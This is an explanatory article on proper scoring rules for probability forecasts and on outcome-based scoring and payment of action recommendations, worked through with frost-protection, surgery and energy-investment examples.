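# Proper scoring rules for forecasts versus outcome scoring of action recommendations

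## What is the difference between scoring a forecast and scoring advice?

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a stated probability and an observed outcome into a number. Weather services use scoring rules to check their forecasts. The best known is the Brier score, which dates to a 1950 paper by the meteorologist Glenn Brier. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters cannot improve their expected score by reporting a probability other than the one they believe. It is strictly proper if any other report makes their expected score worse, as is true of the Brier score.

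Advice often recommends an action, as when a broker says to sell or a surgeon says to operate. Such advice can be graded by how things went for the person who followed it, much as a forecast is graded against what happened. But the guarantee that comes with a proper scoring rule does not carry over so easily, more because of what the scorer can observe and has to assume than because of anyone's skill or honesty.

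An adviser, which may be a person or an AI system, gives a forecast or a recommendation. A decision maker acts on it, and a scorer, who may well be the decision maker, grades or pays the adviser. A forecast is a stated probability that a defined event will happen, such as a 30 per cent chance of frost tonight. A recommendation is a named action that the adviser says the decision maker should take, such as protecting the crop. A recommendation usually depends on both a forecast and a view about which results are worth the effort or expense, so a grower who hears only "protect the crop" cannot work out that the adviser put the chance of frost at 30 per cent.

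### Frost

Suppose the probability of frost tonight is 0.3. Protecting the crop costs 20 and, for simplicity, saves all of it. Frost on an unprotected crop costs 100. Protecting the crop does not change the weather, and in the morning everyone sees whether frost came.

The expected value of a choice is the sum of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. Here the results are costs, so the choice with the lower expected value is better.

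| Action | Cost if frost comes (0.3) | Cost if it does not (0.7) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Leave unprotected | 100 | 0 | 30 |

The grower should protect. *Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) gives the general rule that a user of weather forecasts who can pay a cost C to avoid a loss L should act when the probability of the event is higher than C/L. This grower's threshold is 20/100, or 0.2, and the forecast probability of 0.3 is above it. A neighbour with a cheaper crop, who would lose only 50, has a threshold of 0.4, so the right recommendation for the neighbour, given the same forecast, is not to protect.

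In 1982, Katz, Murphy and Winkler studied this choice for orchard growers in the Yakima Valley in Washington State. *Frost Forecasting and Monitoring*, a chapter from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, reports their estimate that the US National Weather Service's frost forecasts of the 1970s were worth 34 per cent of the total value of apple production, and 22 per cent for peaches, compared with relying on climate records alone.

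Scoring advice by its result can favour the worse advice. If the adviser says "protect", the grower spends 20, and on seven nights out of ten no frost comes and the spending proves unnecessary. An adviser who said "leave it" would have scored better on each of those seven nights, even though that advice costs the grower 10 more on average. Scoring over more nights helps, but slowly. Over ten such nights, if the weather on each is independent of the rest, never protecting is still cheaper than always protecting about 15 per cent of the time, and the two cost the same another 23 per cent of the time.

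Decision analysts regard this as elementary. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, quote one of them, Ward Edwards, who called a decision "a bet" whose quality depends on the stakes and the odds at the time. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, apply the same standard to laboratory studies. If participants see a weather forecast and choose whether to carry an umbrella, the researcher should judge whether their choice was the best one given the forecast and the scoring that the researcher had announced. Carrying an umbrella is not necessarily a mistake if the simulated day stays dry.

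### Surgery or physiotherapy

A patient can have surgery, which has a 0.50 probability of recovery, or physiotherapy, which has a 0.25 probability. We can observe only the result of the treatment the patient takes. If the patient cares only about recovery, the adviser should recommend surgery, even though half of the patients who follow this advice will not recover.

So far this resembles the frost case, but here the choice alters the chance of the event, and the scorer never learns what would have happened under the action not taken. The grower who protected the crop on a mild night knows that leaving it alone would have lost nothing, whereas the patient whose operation failed doesn't know how physiotherapy would have turned out.

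The figures 0.50 and 0.25 are conditional forecasts, meaning that each is the probability of an outcome if the patient takes a particular action. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, describe the same situation with a company choosing between solar and wind energy. An ordinary forecaster predicts what will happen, but the company wants predictions of what would happen under each option, and only the prediction for the option it chooses can be checked.

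Machine learning researchers study this as the difference between full information, where a learner sees the reward every option would have given, and "bandit" feedback, where it sees only the reward from the option it picked. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) states that a learner in the bandit setting has no direct way to assess an action it does not play.

A single result can teach the scorer something if the scorer did not already know how likely each option was to succeed. If a scorer knows that one of two treatments, surgery and an alternative, works half the time and the other a quarter of the time, but not which is which, one failed operation should lower the scorer's probability that surgery was the right choice from 50 to 40 per cent, and one successful operation should raise it to 67. Baron and Hershey acknowledge that an outcome can be indirect evidence of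 what the decision maker knew, and that a run of similar cases can teach people the probabilities. But when the scorer already knows everything the adviser knew, the outcome adds nothing about the quality of the advice. Baron and Hershey found that people still rate the advice lower after a bad result, and *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) confirmed this with a much larger sample.

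### Utility and regret

The arithmetic above gives every unit of cost equal weight and leaves out anything a patient might want besides recovery. A more general measure is utility, a number for how much the decision maker values an outcome, used to weigh risks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines an action's expected utility as the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A grower who would go bankrupt after losing 100 may reasonably protect at probabilities well under 0.2. A patient may dread the operation itself. If going through it is as bad for that patient as losing more than a quarter of the value of recovering, physiotherapy has the higher expected utility and the adviser who recommends surgery is wrong, even though the probabilities are unchanged.

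Regret is the expected utility lost by taking the recommended action instead of the best available one. In the frost example, if utility is measured in the same units as the costs, "leave it" has a regret of 10 and "protect" has a regret of zero, whatever the weather turns out to be. In the everyday sense of the word, by contrast, a grower who protected on a mild night might well regret spending the 20. The machine learning usage is closer to the one here. *Bandits with Side Observations* (2018) defines a learner's regret as the gap between the largest total reward it could have achieved and the reward expected from the choices it made.

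That work also illustrates how much it matters to see the outcomes of unchosen options. With full information, a learner that always picks the option with the best average so far has regret that stays under a fixed bound, however many rounds it runs. With bandit feedback, the same learner's regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, because a few unlucky early results can make it stop choosing the better option permanently. It fails only because it doesn't see what the other options would have returned. Other methods can limit regret to logarithmic growth under bandit feedback.

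Ideally, a scorer would measure the regret of a piece of advice. Calculating regret requires the probabilities and the decision maker's utilities, and a single observed result supplies neither. Baron and Hershey say that the outcome carries no information about the utilities at all.

### Rewarding honesty and measuring quality

A score can give an adviser a reason to be honest, and it can show the scorer how good the advice was. Matheson and Winkler separated these two purposes in 1976, in a passage that *Prior knowledge elicitation* (2021) quotes. They wrote that a scoring rule is meant to encourage care and honesty when the aim is to elicit probabilities from an expert, and to measure how good the probabilities are when the aim is evaluation.

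Paying an adviser by results can encourage good advice without measuring how good it is. Suppose a clinic pays its adviser a fixed bonus for each patient who recovers. Recommending surgery earns half a bonus on average and recommending physiotherapy earns a quarter, so an adviser who wants the money, and whose patients care only about recovering, has good reason to recommend surgery. Chen and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for the energy company, which could offer its expert a share of the profit. After a year, the clinic knows that about half of its patients recovered, but to judge the advice it also needs to know how many would have recovered with physiotherapy, and it cannot learn that from the bonuses.

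A scorer can also measure advice without giving any incentive. For example, a researcher who has set the probabilities in an experiment can compute the exact regret of every recommendation without telling the participants. Hullman and colleagues warn that if the rule that rewards people differs from the rule that evaluates them, the same action means different things under the two rules. Suppose an adviser earns one point for saying "protect" when frost comes or "leave it" when it does not. If the probability of frost is 0.3, the adviser does best by saying "leave it", which is right seven nights in ten. A grower who then grades the advice by its cost sees a regret of 10 and may conclude that the adviser has poor judgment, even though "leave it" was the best answer under the reward rule. Under that rule "protect" signals a probability above 0.5, but under the grower's costs it signals a probability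 above 0.2. Hullman and colleagues make an exception for probabilities obtained with a proper scoring rule. An honestly reported 0.3 means the same thing under any proper rule, so a scorer can later evaluate it with a different one.

Honesty needs an incentive because a scorer can rarely check it directly. In *What is a good forecast?*, the meteorologist Allan Murphy (1993) distinguished three ways a forecast can be good: consistency (it matches what the forecaster believes), quality (it matches what happens) and value (it benefits the people who use it). Brooks and Doswell (1996) applied this scheme in a study comparing forecasts with observations, but had to leave consistency out. A scorer can judge quality from a record of forecasts and weather, and value if the users' costs are added, but the record doesn't include what the forecaster privately believed.

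### What can differ between the two kinds of scoring

Scoring a forecast and scoring a recommendation by its outcome can differ in three ways. The first is whether the scorer can see the outcome regardless of what the adviser recommended. Anyone can check in the morning whether there was frost, but a scorer can see how a patient recovers under physiotherapy only if the patient had it.

Advice may change the outcome, and it may also change whether the scorer sees it. The two effects often occur together, but either can occur alone. A recommendation against a biopsy does not alter whether a lump is malignant, though it may mean that nobody finds out. A published forecast that a bank will fail can help cause the failure, which everyone can then see.

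Finally, grading advice by its outcome depends on somebody's values. A forecast of 0.3 gets a Brier score of 0.09 if the night stays mild and 0.49 if frost comes, and the scorer doesn't need to know anything about crops to calculate it. Grading "protect" requires one particular grower's figures, the 20 and the 100, and the same recommendation on the same night was a mistake for the neighbour with the cheaper crop.

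These differences don't follow from the choice between a forecast and a recommendation alone. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026), a paper on paying advisers who may be language models, describes a score for recommendations that works much like a proper score for forecasts. The scorer waits for the outcome and credits the adviser with what the recommended action would have been worth to the decision maker, whether or not the decision maker took it. In the frost example, "leave it" would earn 0 on a mild night and minus 100 on a frosty one, even if the grower ignored the advice and protected. The adviser then does best by recommending the best action for the grower, provided that the report cannot shift the odds of the outcome, the scorer knows the grower's costs, and the adviser has no stake of its own in what the grower does. The frost example can meet all of these conditions. Asking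 for a forecast does not by itself ensure that the adviser can be scored. If the patient has the operation, the adviser's 0.25 for physiotherapy is still a valid probability, but no scorer can ever check it against a result.

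## Why does a proper scoring rule reward an honest probability?

Suppose an adviser believes that an event has probability p and reports a probability q, which may or may not be the same number. The Brier score will be (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it doesn't. Weighting the two results by the adviser's own belief gives the score the adviser should expect:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

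The term p(1 − p) reflects the adviser's uncertainty about the event and doesn't depend on the report q. The other term is the squared distance between the report and the belief p, which is zero if q = p and positive otherwise. The Brier score is therefore strictly proper, because only the honest report gives the best expected score.

An adviser who believes an event has a probability of 0.7 and reports 0.7 expects a Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better. Reporting 0.9 raises the expected score to 0.25, and reporting certainty raises it to 0.30.

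The p in this formula is a belief, and the belief may be wrong. An adviser who sincerely believes 0.9 about events that happen seven times in ten will report 0.9, expect an average score of 0.09 and get 0.25. The Brier score penalises this mistake as much as a lie of the same size. *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), a set of teaching notes, therefore treats honesty and accuracy as separate exercises. Honest reporting gives forecasters the best score they can expect given their beliefs, and in the long run a forecaster who knows the true probability scores better than one who doesn't.

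### The logarithmic score

The logarithmic score gives a penalty of −ln q if the event happens and −ln(1 − q) if it doesn't. The expected penalty is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q). Its slope with respect to q is (q − p) / (q(1 − q)), which is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above it. The expected penalty is therefore lowest only at q = p, so this score is strictly proper too.

If an adviser believes the probability is 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives an expected penalty of 0.61, and reporting 0.9 raises it to 0.76. Reporting 1 makes the expected penalty infinite, because the adviser is giving zero probability to an outcome they believe has a 0.3 chance.

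Because the logarithmic score penalises near-certain forecasts so heavily when they are wrong, it can rank forecasters differently from the Brier score. If an event has probability 0.10 and one adviser always says 0.01 while another always says 0.20, the Brier score favours the first and the logarithmic score favours the second. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, note that proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with an infinite record, and they advise choosing the rule to suit the application. One argument for the logarithmic score is that, when there are three or more possible outcomes, it is essentially the only proper score that depends solely on the probability given to the outcome that occurred. McCutcheon, in *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring*, proves this without the smoothness assumption that an earlier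 proof needed.

### Scores that fail to reward honesty

Absolute error, the distance between the report and the outcome, is not a proper scoring rule. Its expected value is p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q, or p + q(1 − 2p), which is a straight line in q. The expected error is therefore smallest at q = 1 when p is above one half and at q = 0 when p is below one half, so the adviser does best to claim certainty in both cases.

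Another simple score checks only whether the adviser was on the right side of 0.5. An adviser who believes the probability is 0.7 sees a 0.3 chance of being on the wrong side, whether they report 0.51 or 1. Unlike absolute error, this score doesn't reward exaggeration, but it doesn't discourage it either, so it is proper but not strictly proper. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) notes this for a general version of the score.

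| Expected penalty if the adviser believes 0.7 | Reports 0.7 | Reports 0.9 | Reports 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Logarithmic score | 0.61 | 0.76 | infinite |
| Absolute error | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Wrong side of 50 per cent | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

### Every proper rule comes from a convex curve

Reversing the sign, so that the score is a payment and higher is better, makes it easier to see what proper rules have in common. Each report then sets two payments, one if the event happens and one if it doesn't. On a graph with the adviser's belief along the bottom, from 0 to 1, and the expected payment up the side, each report the adviser could choose is a straight line. The line's height at the left edge is the payment if the event doesn't happen, and its height at the right edge is the payment if it does.

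Now take a convex curve G, one that bends upwards like a bowl, and let each report q select the tangent to the curve at q. The two payments are the heights of that tangent at the edges:

- if the event happens, G(q) + (1 − q)G′(q)
- if it does not, G(q) − qG′(q)

where G′(q) is the slope at q. A convex curve never goes below its tangents. An adviser with belief p wants the tangent that is highest at p, and none can be higher there than the curve itself, which the tangent at p touches. The honest report is therefore a best one, and it is the only best one if the curve has no straight stretches or corners that let two reports share a line.

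For the Brier score with its sign reversed, the curve is G(p) = −p(1 − p). At a belief of 0.7, the curve's height is −0.21 and the height of the tangent drawn at 0.9 is −0.25. A forecaster who believes 0.7 but reports 0.9 therefore lowers their expected score by 0.04.

Apart from technical conditions on infinite scores, every proper rule also comes from a convex curve, because honest advisers are always on the highest available line and the upper edge of a collection of straight lines is convex. For the score that checks only whether a forecast is on the right side of 50 per cent, the curve is a V with its corner at one half. It has only two lines, apart from the one for a report of exactly 0.5, so all reports above one half earn the same score. Chen and colleagues give a more extreme example, a flat payment of $5 whatever the expert says, which is proper but gives no reason to be accurate.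 The curve also determines which users' decisions count most in the score. The Brier score weights all action thresholds equally.

The upward bend gives advisers a reason to learn more before they report. Suppose an adviser who believes 0.7 could consult a second weather model that is equally likely to move this belief to 0.5 or 0.9. The expected Brier score would drop from 0.21 to 0.17, the average of 0.25 and 0.09. *Incentive contracts and strictly proper scoring rules* builds on this by describing when a decision maker can use a proper rule as a contract that makes an expert gather the right amount of information.

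### From Brier to the general theorem

Border's lecture notes *Convexity and incentive design* trace the practice of putting rough probabilities on weather forecasts to W. E. Cooke in Western Australia in 1905. An American critic, E. B. Garriott, replied that "our public insist upon having our forecasts expressed concisely and in unequivocal terms".

In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) complained that scoring systems led forecasters to hedge, because it was often easier to work out which forecast would score well than to work out the weather. He proposed scoring forecasts by their squared error, summed over both outcomes, so his scores run from 0 to 2 and are twice the ones used here. In his example, it rained on three occasions out of ten. A forecaster who said 0.3 every time would have scored 0.42, while one who said 0.2 every time would have done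 worse, at 0.44.

Waghmare and Ziegel credit Brier with showing that the rule rewards honesty. Border finds the argument hard to follow, and this seems fair, since Brier works out only the case of a forecaster who gives the same forecast on every occasion. I. J. Good proved the corresponding result for the logarithmic score shortly afterwards. In 1956 John McCarthy stated the theorem about convex functions without proving it. In a letter to the economist Martin Shubik, McCarthy (1981) described the problem as how to pay a weatherman so that he reveals his real probabilities and also runs the experiments his client would want. The solution was equivalent to selling the weatherman the client's business and adding a fair side bet on the weather. The letter also mentions that someone had found an error in the case of just two kinds of weather, which McCarthy never fully understood.

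Hendrickson and Buehler published a full proof in 1971, and in the same year Leonard Savage used proper rules as a foundation for the theory of subjective probability. Gneiting and Raftery later gave a simpler theorem that covers forecasts of almost any quantity.

### How many forecasts does it take?

A proper scoring rule favours an honest adviser on average, but a dishonest one can easily score better on a single event. Suppose an event has probability 0.7, and one adviser says 0.7 while another says 0.9. If the event happens, the honest adviser scores 0.09 and the exaggerator 0.01. If it doesn't, they score 0.49 and 0.81. Lower scores are better, so the exaggerator wins 70 per cent of the time, by 0.08. The honest adviser wins the other 30 per cent of the time, by 0.32, and so has an average advantage of 0.04 per event.

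The standard deviation of the gap is about 0.18, over four times its average. The uncertainty in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of events, so the expected gap reaches two standard errors after 84 independent events. Even then, the exaggerator would be ahead about 2 per cent of the time. The number of events needed is 16p(1 − p)/(q − p)², so halving the exaggeration quadruples it, and exposing an adviser who says 0.8 instead of 0.7 would take 336 events. Forecasts that all depend on the same cold front provide much less evidence than the same number of independent forecasts.

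Over ten events, the exaggerator has the better score about 15 per cent of the time. In the frost example, never protecting the crop cost less equally often. In that example at least, a proper score distinguishes good advisers from bad no faster than the grower's costs do.

Comparisons also need both advisers to forecast the same events. Border gives the example of the television weatherman in the film *L.A. Story*, who can forecast days ahead because the weather in Los Angeles never changes. Meteorologists often correct for differences in difficulty with a skill score, which measures how far a forecaster improves on a reference such as the historical average. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the score they start from is proper. The reference forecast's score also depends on the outcomes, so dividing by it can give a misreported probability a better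 expected score than an honest one. For the Brier score, this advantage becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows.

### Contests

If a contest gives its only prize to the best score, a forecaster who wants the prize cares about rank and has little reason to care about their average score. Suppose 100 people forecast ten independent events, all believe that each event has probability 0.7, and ties for first place are broken by drawing lots. If everyone reports 0.7, everyone ties and has a 1 per cent chance of the prize. If one entrant instead reports 0.9 for every event, they win outright whenever nine or ten of the events happen, which is about 15 per cent of the time. The switch worsens their expected Brier score but makes them about fifteen times more likely to win.

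Once several entrants exaggerate, one way to get ahead of them is to exaggerate more. The organiser can avoid this problem by paying everyone in proportion to their own score. Waghmare and Ziegel mention two public forecasting tournaments that use proper scores, Good Judgement Open (the Brier score) and Metaculus (the logarithmic score). These scores encourage honest forecasts only to the extent that entrants care more about their score than their ranking.

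### What the guarantee requires

The guarantee holds if the forecaster cares only about the expected score, the event is clearly defined, the scorer always finds out whether it happened, and the forecast doesn't affect whether it happens.

"Frost" could mean ice on the grass or an air temperature below zero at head height. If the adviser expects the scorer to check the thermometer, the best report is the probability that it will read below zero, even if the grower wanted to know about ice on the grass.

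Missing results distort reports in a similar way. Suppose the scorer hears about every frost, because growers complain, but records only half of the mild nights. An adviser who believes the probability of frost is 0.3 then gets the best expected score by reporting about 0.46, the probability of frost among the scored nights.

If a report influences the event, a dishonest report can score better than an honest one. An adviser who says a bank is certain to fail, and so sets off a run that makes it fail, gets a perfect score. A report can also determine which outcome the scorer sees.

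An adviser with an outside interest may face almost no penalty for a small lie, since the expected penalty grows with the square of the lie's size. Suppose an adviser who sells frost protection believes that the chance of frost is 0.15. The grower's threshold for buying is 0.2, so an honest report means no sale. Reporting 0.21 gets the sale and worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.0036. Even if the scorer deducts 100 for each point of Brier score, a commission of 1 more than covers the expected loss of 0.36.

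### Risk aversion

The scorer could deter that lie by raising the payment per point, but this also makes the gamble larger, and many people dislike gambles. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller (2012) show in *Proper Scoring Rules and Risk Aversion* that, under a proper rule with two possible outcomes, a risk-averse forecaster moves the report towards 50 per cent, and moves it further the more risk-averse they are. An honest report of 0.7 gives a Brier score of 0.09 or 0.49, while a report of 0.6 gives 0.16 or 0.36. The report of 0.6 scores slightly worse on average, but its score varies less.

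Under the logarithmic score, an exact formula gives the report of a risk-averse forecaster whose dislike of a given gamble doesn't depend on wealth. The log-odds of the report equal the log-odds of the true belief, ln(p/(1 − p)), divided by 1 + αb, where α measures risk aversion and b is the money at stake per point of score. If αb is 1, a belief of 0.7 becomes a report of 0.60, and a belief of 0.15 becomes a report of 0.30. A grower who buys protection when the probability exceeds 0.2 would then pay for protection that the adviser's real belief of 0.15 did not justify.

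Cutting the payments to a tenth brings the two reports to 0.68 and 0.17, and the grower makes the right choice again. But in the same model, forecasters who judge gambles in proportion to what they stand to gain shade their reports just as much however small the payments are. Smaller payments also reduce what a forecaster loses by lying for a commission. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller cite experiments in which people were markedly risk-averse even over small sums, and urge caution with studies that used proper rules to measure participants' beliefs.

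If the scorer knows how the adviser values money, it can adjust the payments so that their value to the adviser follows a proper rule. Without that knowledge, the scorer can offer a fixed prize and use the score to set the chance of winning it, for example as 1 minus the Brier score. An adviser who believes 0.7 then has a 79 per cent chance of winning by reporting 0.7 and a 78 per cent chance by reporting 0.6. Risk aversion no longer matters, because there are only two possible results and everyone prefers a better chance of winning. This assumes that the adviser takes probabilities at face value, and people who overweight small chances and underweight large ones may still misreport. For groups, Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller propose a way to estimate the average belief when the scorer knows how risk attitudes vary across the population but not each person's attitude.

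### Calibration

A forecaster is calibrated if the events they give probability p happen in a fraction p of cases. Scorers can check this from a long enough record. Brier reports a series of 85 rain forecasts in which it rained on only half of the occasions when the forecasters had put the chance at 80 per cent or more. He suggested that they adjust their scale.

A calibrated forecaster may still be of little use. If frost comes on 30 per cent of nights, an adviser who gives a 0.3 probability of frost every night, without looking at the sky, is calibrated over a season. Gneiting and Raftery note that forecasts based on historical averages are calibrated by construction but often lack sharpness, meaning that they spread their probability over a wide range of outcomes. If the scorer grades only calibration, an adviser could give the historical average even on nights when they expect something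 quite different.

The Brier score depends on both properties. If frost came on a fraction f of the nights when an adviser reported q, the average score on those nights is f(1 − f) + (q − f)², which is the earlier formula with the observed frequency in place of the belief. The squared term measures the error in calibration. The term f(1 − f) is small only if the adviser has sorted the nights into groups in which frost almost always or almost never comes.

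Suppose one adviser always gives a 0.3 chance of frost, while another says 0.1 on half of the nights and 0.5 on the other half and is right about both frequencies. Both are calibrated, but the first has an average Brier score of 0.21 and the second 0.17. The second adviser's sharper forecasts also save the grower money. With a constant forecast of 0.3, the grower protects the crop every night, at a cost of 20 per night. With the sharper forecasts, the grower can leave the crop unprotected on the nights with a 0.1 chance of frost, at an expected cost of 10, which lowers the average cost per night to 15.

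## Can payment by results reward an honest recommendation?

One way to score advice is to charge the adviser whatever the grower ends up paying after following it. If the chance of frost is 0.3, the adviser expects to pay 20 after saying "protect" and 30 after saying "leave it", the same amounts the grower expects to pay. An adviser who wants to keep the charge down therefore recommends protecting.

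The adviser can bear just part of the grower's cost. A scorer could pay a fixed fee of 10 a night and deduct a tenth of that cost, which leaves the adviser with 8 for "protect" and an average of 7 for "leave it". The fee makes the job worth taking, and because it is the same for both recommendations, it doesn't affect the choice between them.

### Turning a decision into a scoring rule

A scorer can apply the same charge to a forecast by working out what the grower should do if the adviser's stated probability were right, then charging the adviser the cost of doing that. *Informational Substitutes* (2017) uses this construction to prove that every decision problem has an equivalent proper scoring rule. The adviser can't expect to gain by lying, because an honest forecast already leads the scorer to choose the best action given what the adviser believes.

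The frost score is proper but not strictly proper. The grower's threshold is 0.2, so reports of 0.21 and 0.99 both lead to "protect" and both cost the adviser 20. Hullman and colleagues point out that any choice between two actions gives a rule like this, which scores all probabilities on the same side of a threshold alike. On the graph of expected payments, the convex curve is the higher of two straight lines, −20 and −100p, which cross at p = 0.2.

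Charging for more growers would reveal more about the adviser's belief. If the adviser also bore the costs of the neighbour, whose threshold is 0.4, the score would distinguish beliefs below 0.2, between 0.2 and 0.4, and above 0.4. Now imagine a great many growers who each have 1 to lose, with costs of protection spread evenly between 0 and 1. A report of q leads the growers whose costs are below q to protect and leaves the rest exposed. The average cost per grower is

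q²/2 + (1 − q)y

where y is 1 if frost comes and 0 if it doesn't. This equals half the Brier score plus y/2, and the report has no effect on y/2. So the Brier score is, in effect, a charge for the costs of a whole population of growers. It is strictly proper because any false report would lead some of them to the wrong decision.

### When the grower ignores the advice

A charge based on what the grower actually pays works only if the adviser expects the grower to follow the advice. If the grower always protects, the charge is 20 whatever the adviser says, so the adviser has no reason to prefer one recommendation over another.

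Della Penna's decision-value score doesn't have this weakness, because it credits the adviser with what the recommended action would have been worth even if the decision maker did something else. A scorer can also use it to pay several advisers who disagree, when the decision maker can follow only one.

Della Penna uses "action-neutrality" for the condition that the report can't shift the odds of the outcome. This condition fails if a patient follows the advice and the scorer sees only the result, because the recommendation then determines which treatment's result the scorer sees. A scorer can sometimes avoid this problem by using something that doesn't depend on the treatment. For example, if a scan taken before treatment will show whether a tendon is torn, and the scorer knows how much surgery helps with and without a tear, the scorer can use the scan to work out what each recommendation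 was worth.

### Advisers with something to gain

Scoring rules usually rest on the assumption that advisers care only about their scores. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) drops this assumption because experts often have a stake in the decision their forecast will influence. For example, the seller of frost protection in the previous section believed the chance of frost was 0.15 but could report 0.21 to earn a commission of 1.

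If the seller bears the grower's full costs, that lie raises the expected charge from 15 to 20, and a commission of 1 doesn't cover the difference. If the seller bears only a tenth of the costs, the lie adds just 0.5 to the charge, which the commission does cover. In general, an adviser who bears a share s of the costs gains from misleading the grower for a commission c only if the grower's regret is less than c/s. The grower can therefore lose at most 1 per night to this seller under the full charge, and at most 10 if the seller bears a tenth. The Brier score sets no such limit, because its penalty depends on the size of the lie and not on the harm it does.

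Chen and colleagues describe Boutilier's remedy as compensating experts for what they lose when the decision maker takes an action they like less. The scorer would pay the seller 1 on every night when the grower doesn't protect, so the seller would have no preference about the decision.

Della Penna shows that larger payments can also outweigh an outside interest if that interest has a limit. But larger payments can't deter an adviser who can influence how the outcome is recorded. For example, if the seller also reads the thermometer, doubling the payments doubles the gain from misreading it.

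### Bonuses

Paying for results can reward honest advice even when the scorer sees only the result of the treatment the patient had. The clinic's bonus for each recovery did this.

Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm studied this situation in 2010. In their model, the outcome is either good or bad, and the decision maker takes whichever action the expert reports as most likely to lead to the good one. They worked out which payments give the expert a reason to identify the action that really is most likely to succeed. The simplest is a lump sum for success, which is what the clinic pays. The clinic doesn't need to know how much the patient values recovery, as long as the patient cares about nothing else.

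A lump sum also works for advisers who dislike risk, but a share of the costs may not. Suppose the nightly fee is 10 less a tenth of the grower's cost, and the chance of frost is 0.15. "Leave it" is the better advice and pays 8.5 on average, but it pays nothing if frost comes. "Protect" pays 8 for certain, so a sufficiently risk-averse adviser will say "protect". A lump sum avoids this problem for the same reason as the fixed prize in the previous section. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) proves a related result for forecasts of a yes-or-no event. Setting aside reports of complete certainty, the only scores that keep forecasters honest at every level of risk aversion are a flat payment and a score that pays the higher of two fixed amounts if the outcome the forecaster called more likely occurs, and the lower amount otherwise.

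When results vary in size, a lump sum can reward the wrong advice. In an example from Chen and colleagues, an expert believes that a solar project has a 2/3 chance of making a profit and a wind project a 2/5 chance. Suppose solar would make 3 million if it succeeded, wind would make 10 million, and either would break even if it failed. Wind has the higher expected profit, 4 million against 2 million, but an expert paid a lump sum for any profit will recommend solar.

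### Shares

A fixed share of the profit solves this problem if the company wants to maximise its expected profit. With a 5 per cent share, the adviser expects 200,000 from wind and 100,000 from solar. If the company's utility differs from its profit, the payment has to follow the utility, so the scorer needs to know that utility.

The share must also stay the same at every level of profit. Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Minimum-Regret Contracts for Principal-Expert Problems* gives the example of an expert whose pay rises exponentially with the company's utility, and who will therefore sometimes favour a risky action over a safe one that is better on average. An adviser who shares in gains but not in losses has a similar incentive. Suppose one project makes 2 million for certain, while another is equally likely to make or lose 10 million. A 5 per cent share of the gains alone is worth 100,000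 for the safe project and an average of 250,000 for the gamble, even though the gamble's expected profit is zero. Sharing losses prevents this, but many advisers can't or won't accept a contract that may require them to pay.

Even a fair share gives the adviser too little reason to do research. If market research would raise the company's expected profit by 1 million, an adviser with a 5 per cent share will spend at most 50,000 on it. A larger share encourages more research but gives away more of the profit. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a company that doesn't know what the research costs. They look for the contract that minimises the company's worst-case loss, compared with what it would make if it could direct the research itself.

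Suppose the research is worth V and the adviser's share is a. If the research costs slightly more than aV, the adviser won't do it and the company misses a net gain of almost (1 − a)V. If the research costs nothing, the adviser does it but the company pays the adviser aV. Setting a to one half minimizes the larger of these two losses. With a single adviser, no contract of any other form gives a better guarantee. Few companies would want to give an adviser half their profits, and a company that knows the research is cheap compared with its value can offer much less.

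### Which preferences allow an honest recommendation

Some decision makers don't maximise expected utility, but they still prefer some lotteries to others. A lottery here is the set of probabilities that an action gives to the possible outcomes. Chen and colleagues prove that, apart from a technical condition, a payment can reward an honest recommendation if and only if some convex function ranks the lotteries in the same order as the decision maker does.

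The "if" half uses the tangents from the previous section. The adviser names an action and states the probabilities of its outcomes, and the scorer pays according to the tangent to the convex function at that report. An honest adviser expects a payment equal to the function's value at those probabilities, which is greatest for the action the decision maker likes best. The adviser needs to know the payment formula but not the decision maker's preferences. The decision maker can always take the recommended action, whereas a scheme that elicits honest forecasts for every option generally requires the decision maker to choose at random some of the time.

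The "only if" half holds because, as with forecasts, an adviser's expected payment from the best available report is a convex function of the true probabilities. If no convex function ranks the lotteries as the decision maker does, then for some pair of lotteries the adviser earns at least as much by recommending the worse one.

Expected utility is linear in the probabilities, and linear functions are convex, so anyone who maximises expected utility can get honest advice in this way. The theorem rules this out for people who prefer a mixture of two options to either option alone. Suppose a hospital has one kidney and two equally needy patients, and would rather toss a coin than choose between them. The adviser's expected payment for recommending the coin toss is the average of what the same report would earn if each patient were certain to get the kidney. This average can't exceed the larger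 of the two payments available for naming a patient. So no payment based on who receives the kidney can give the coin toss a higher expected payment than every other recommendation.

### What else the payment can reveal

A decision maker may want an adviser to recommend an action and forecast its results. Paying for the forecast's accuracy with a proper scoring rule can reward a bad recommendation, as Oesterheld and Conitzer show in *Decision Scoring Rules*. They use a version of the Brier score in which higher is better and a perfect forecast earns 1. Suppose the best action has m equally likely outcomes, while another action always leads to the same bad outcome. An honest forecast earns an average of 1/m for the best action and 1 for the bad one, so the adviser recommends the bad one.

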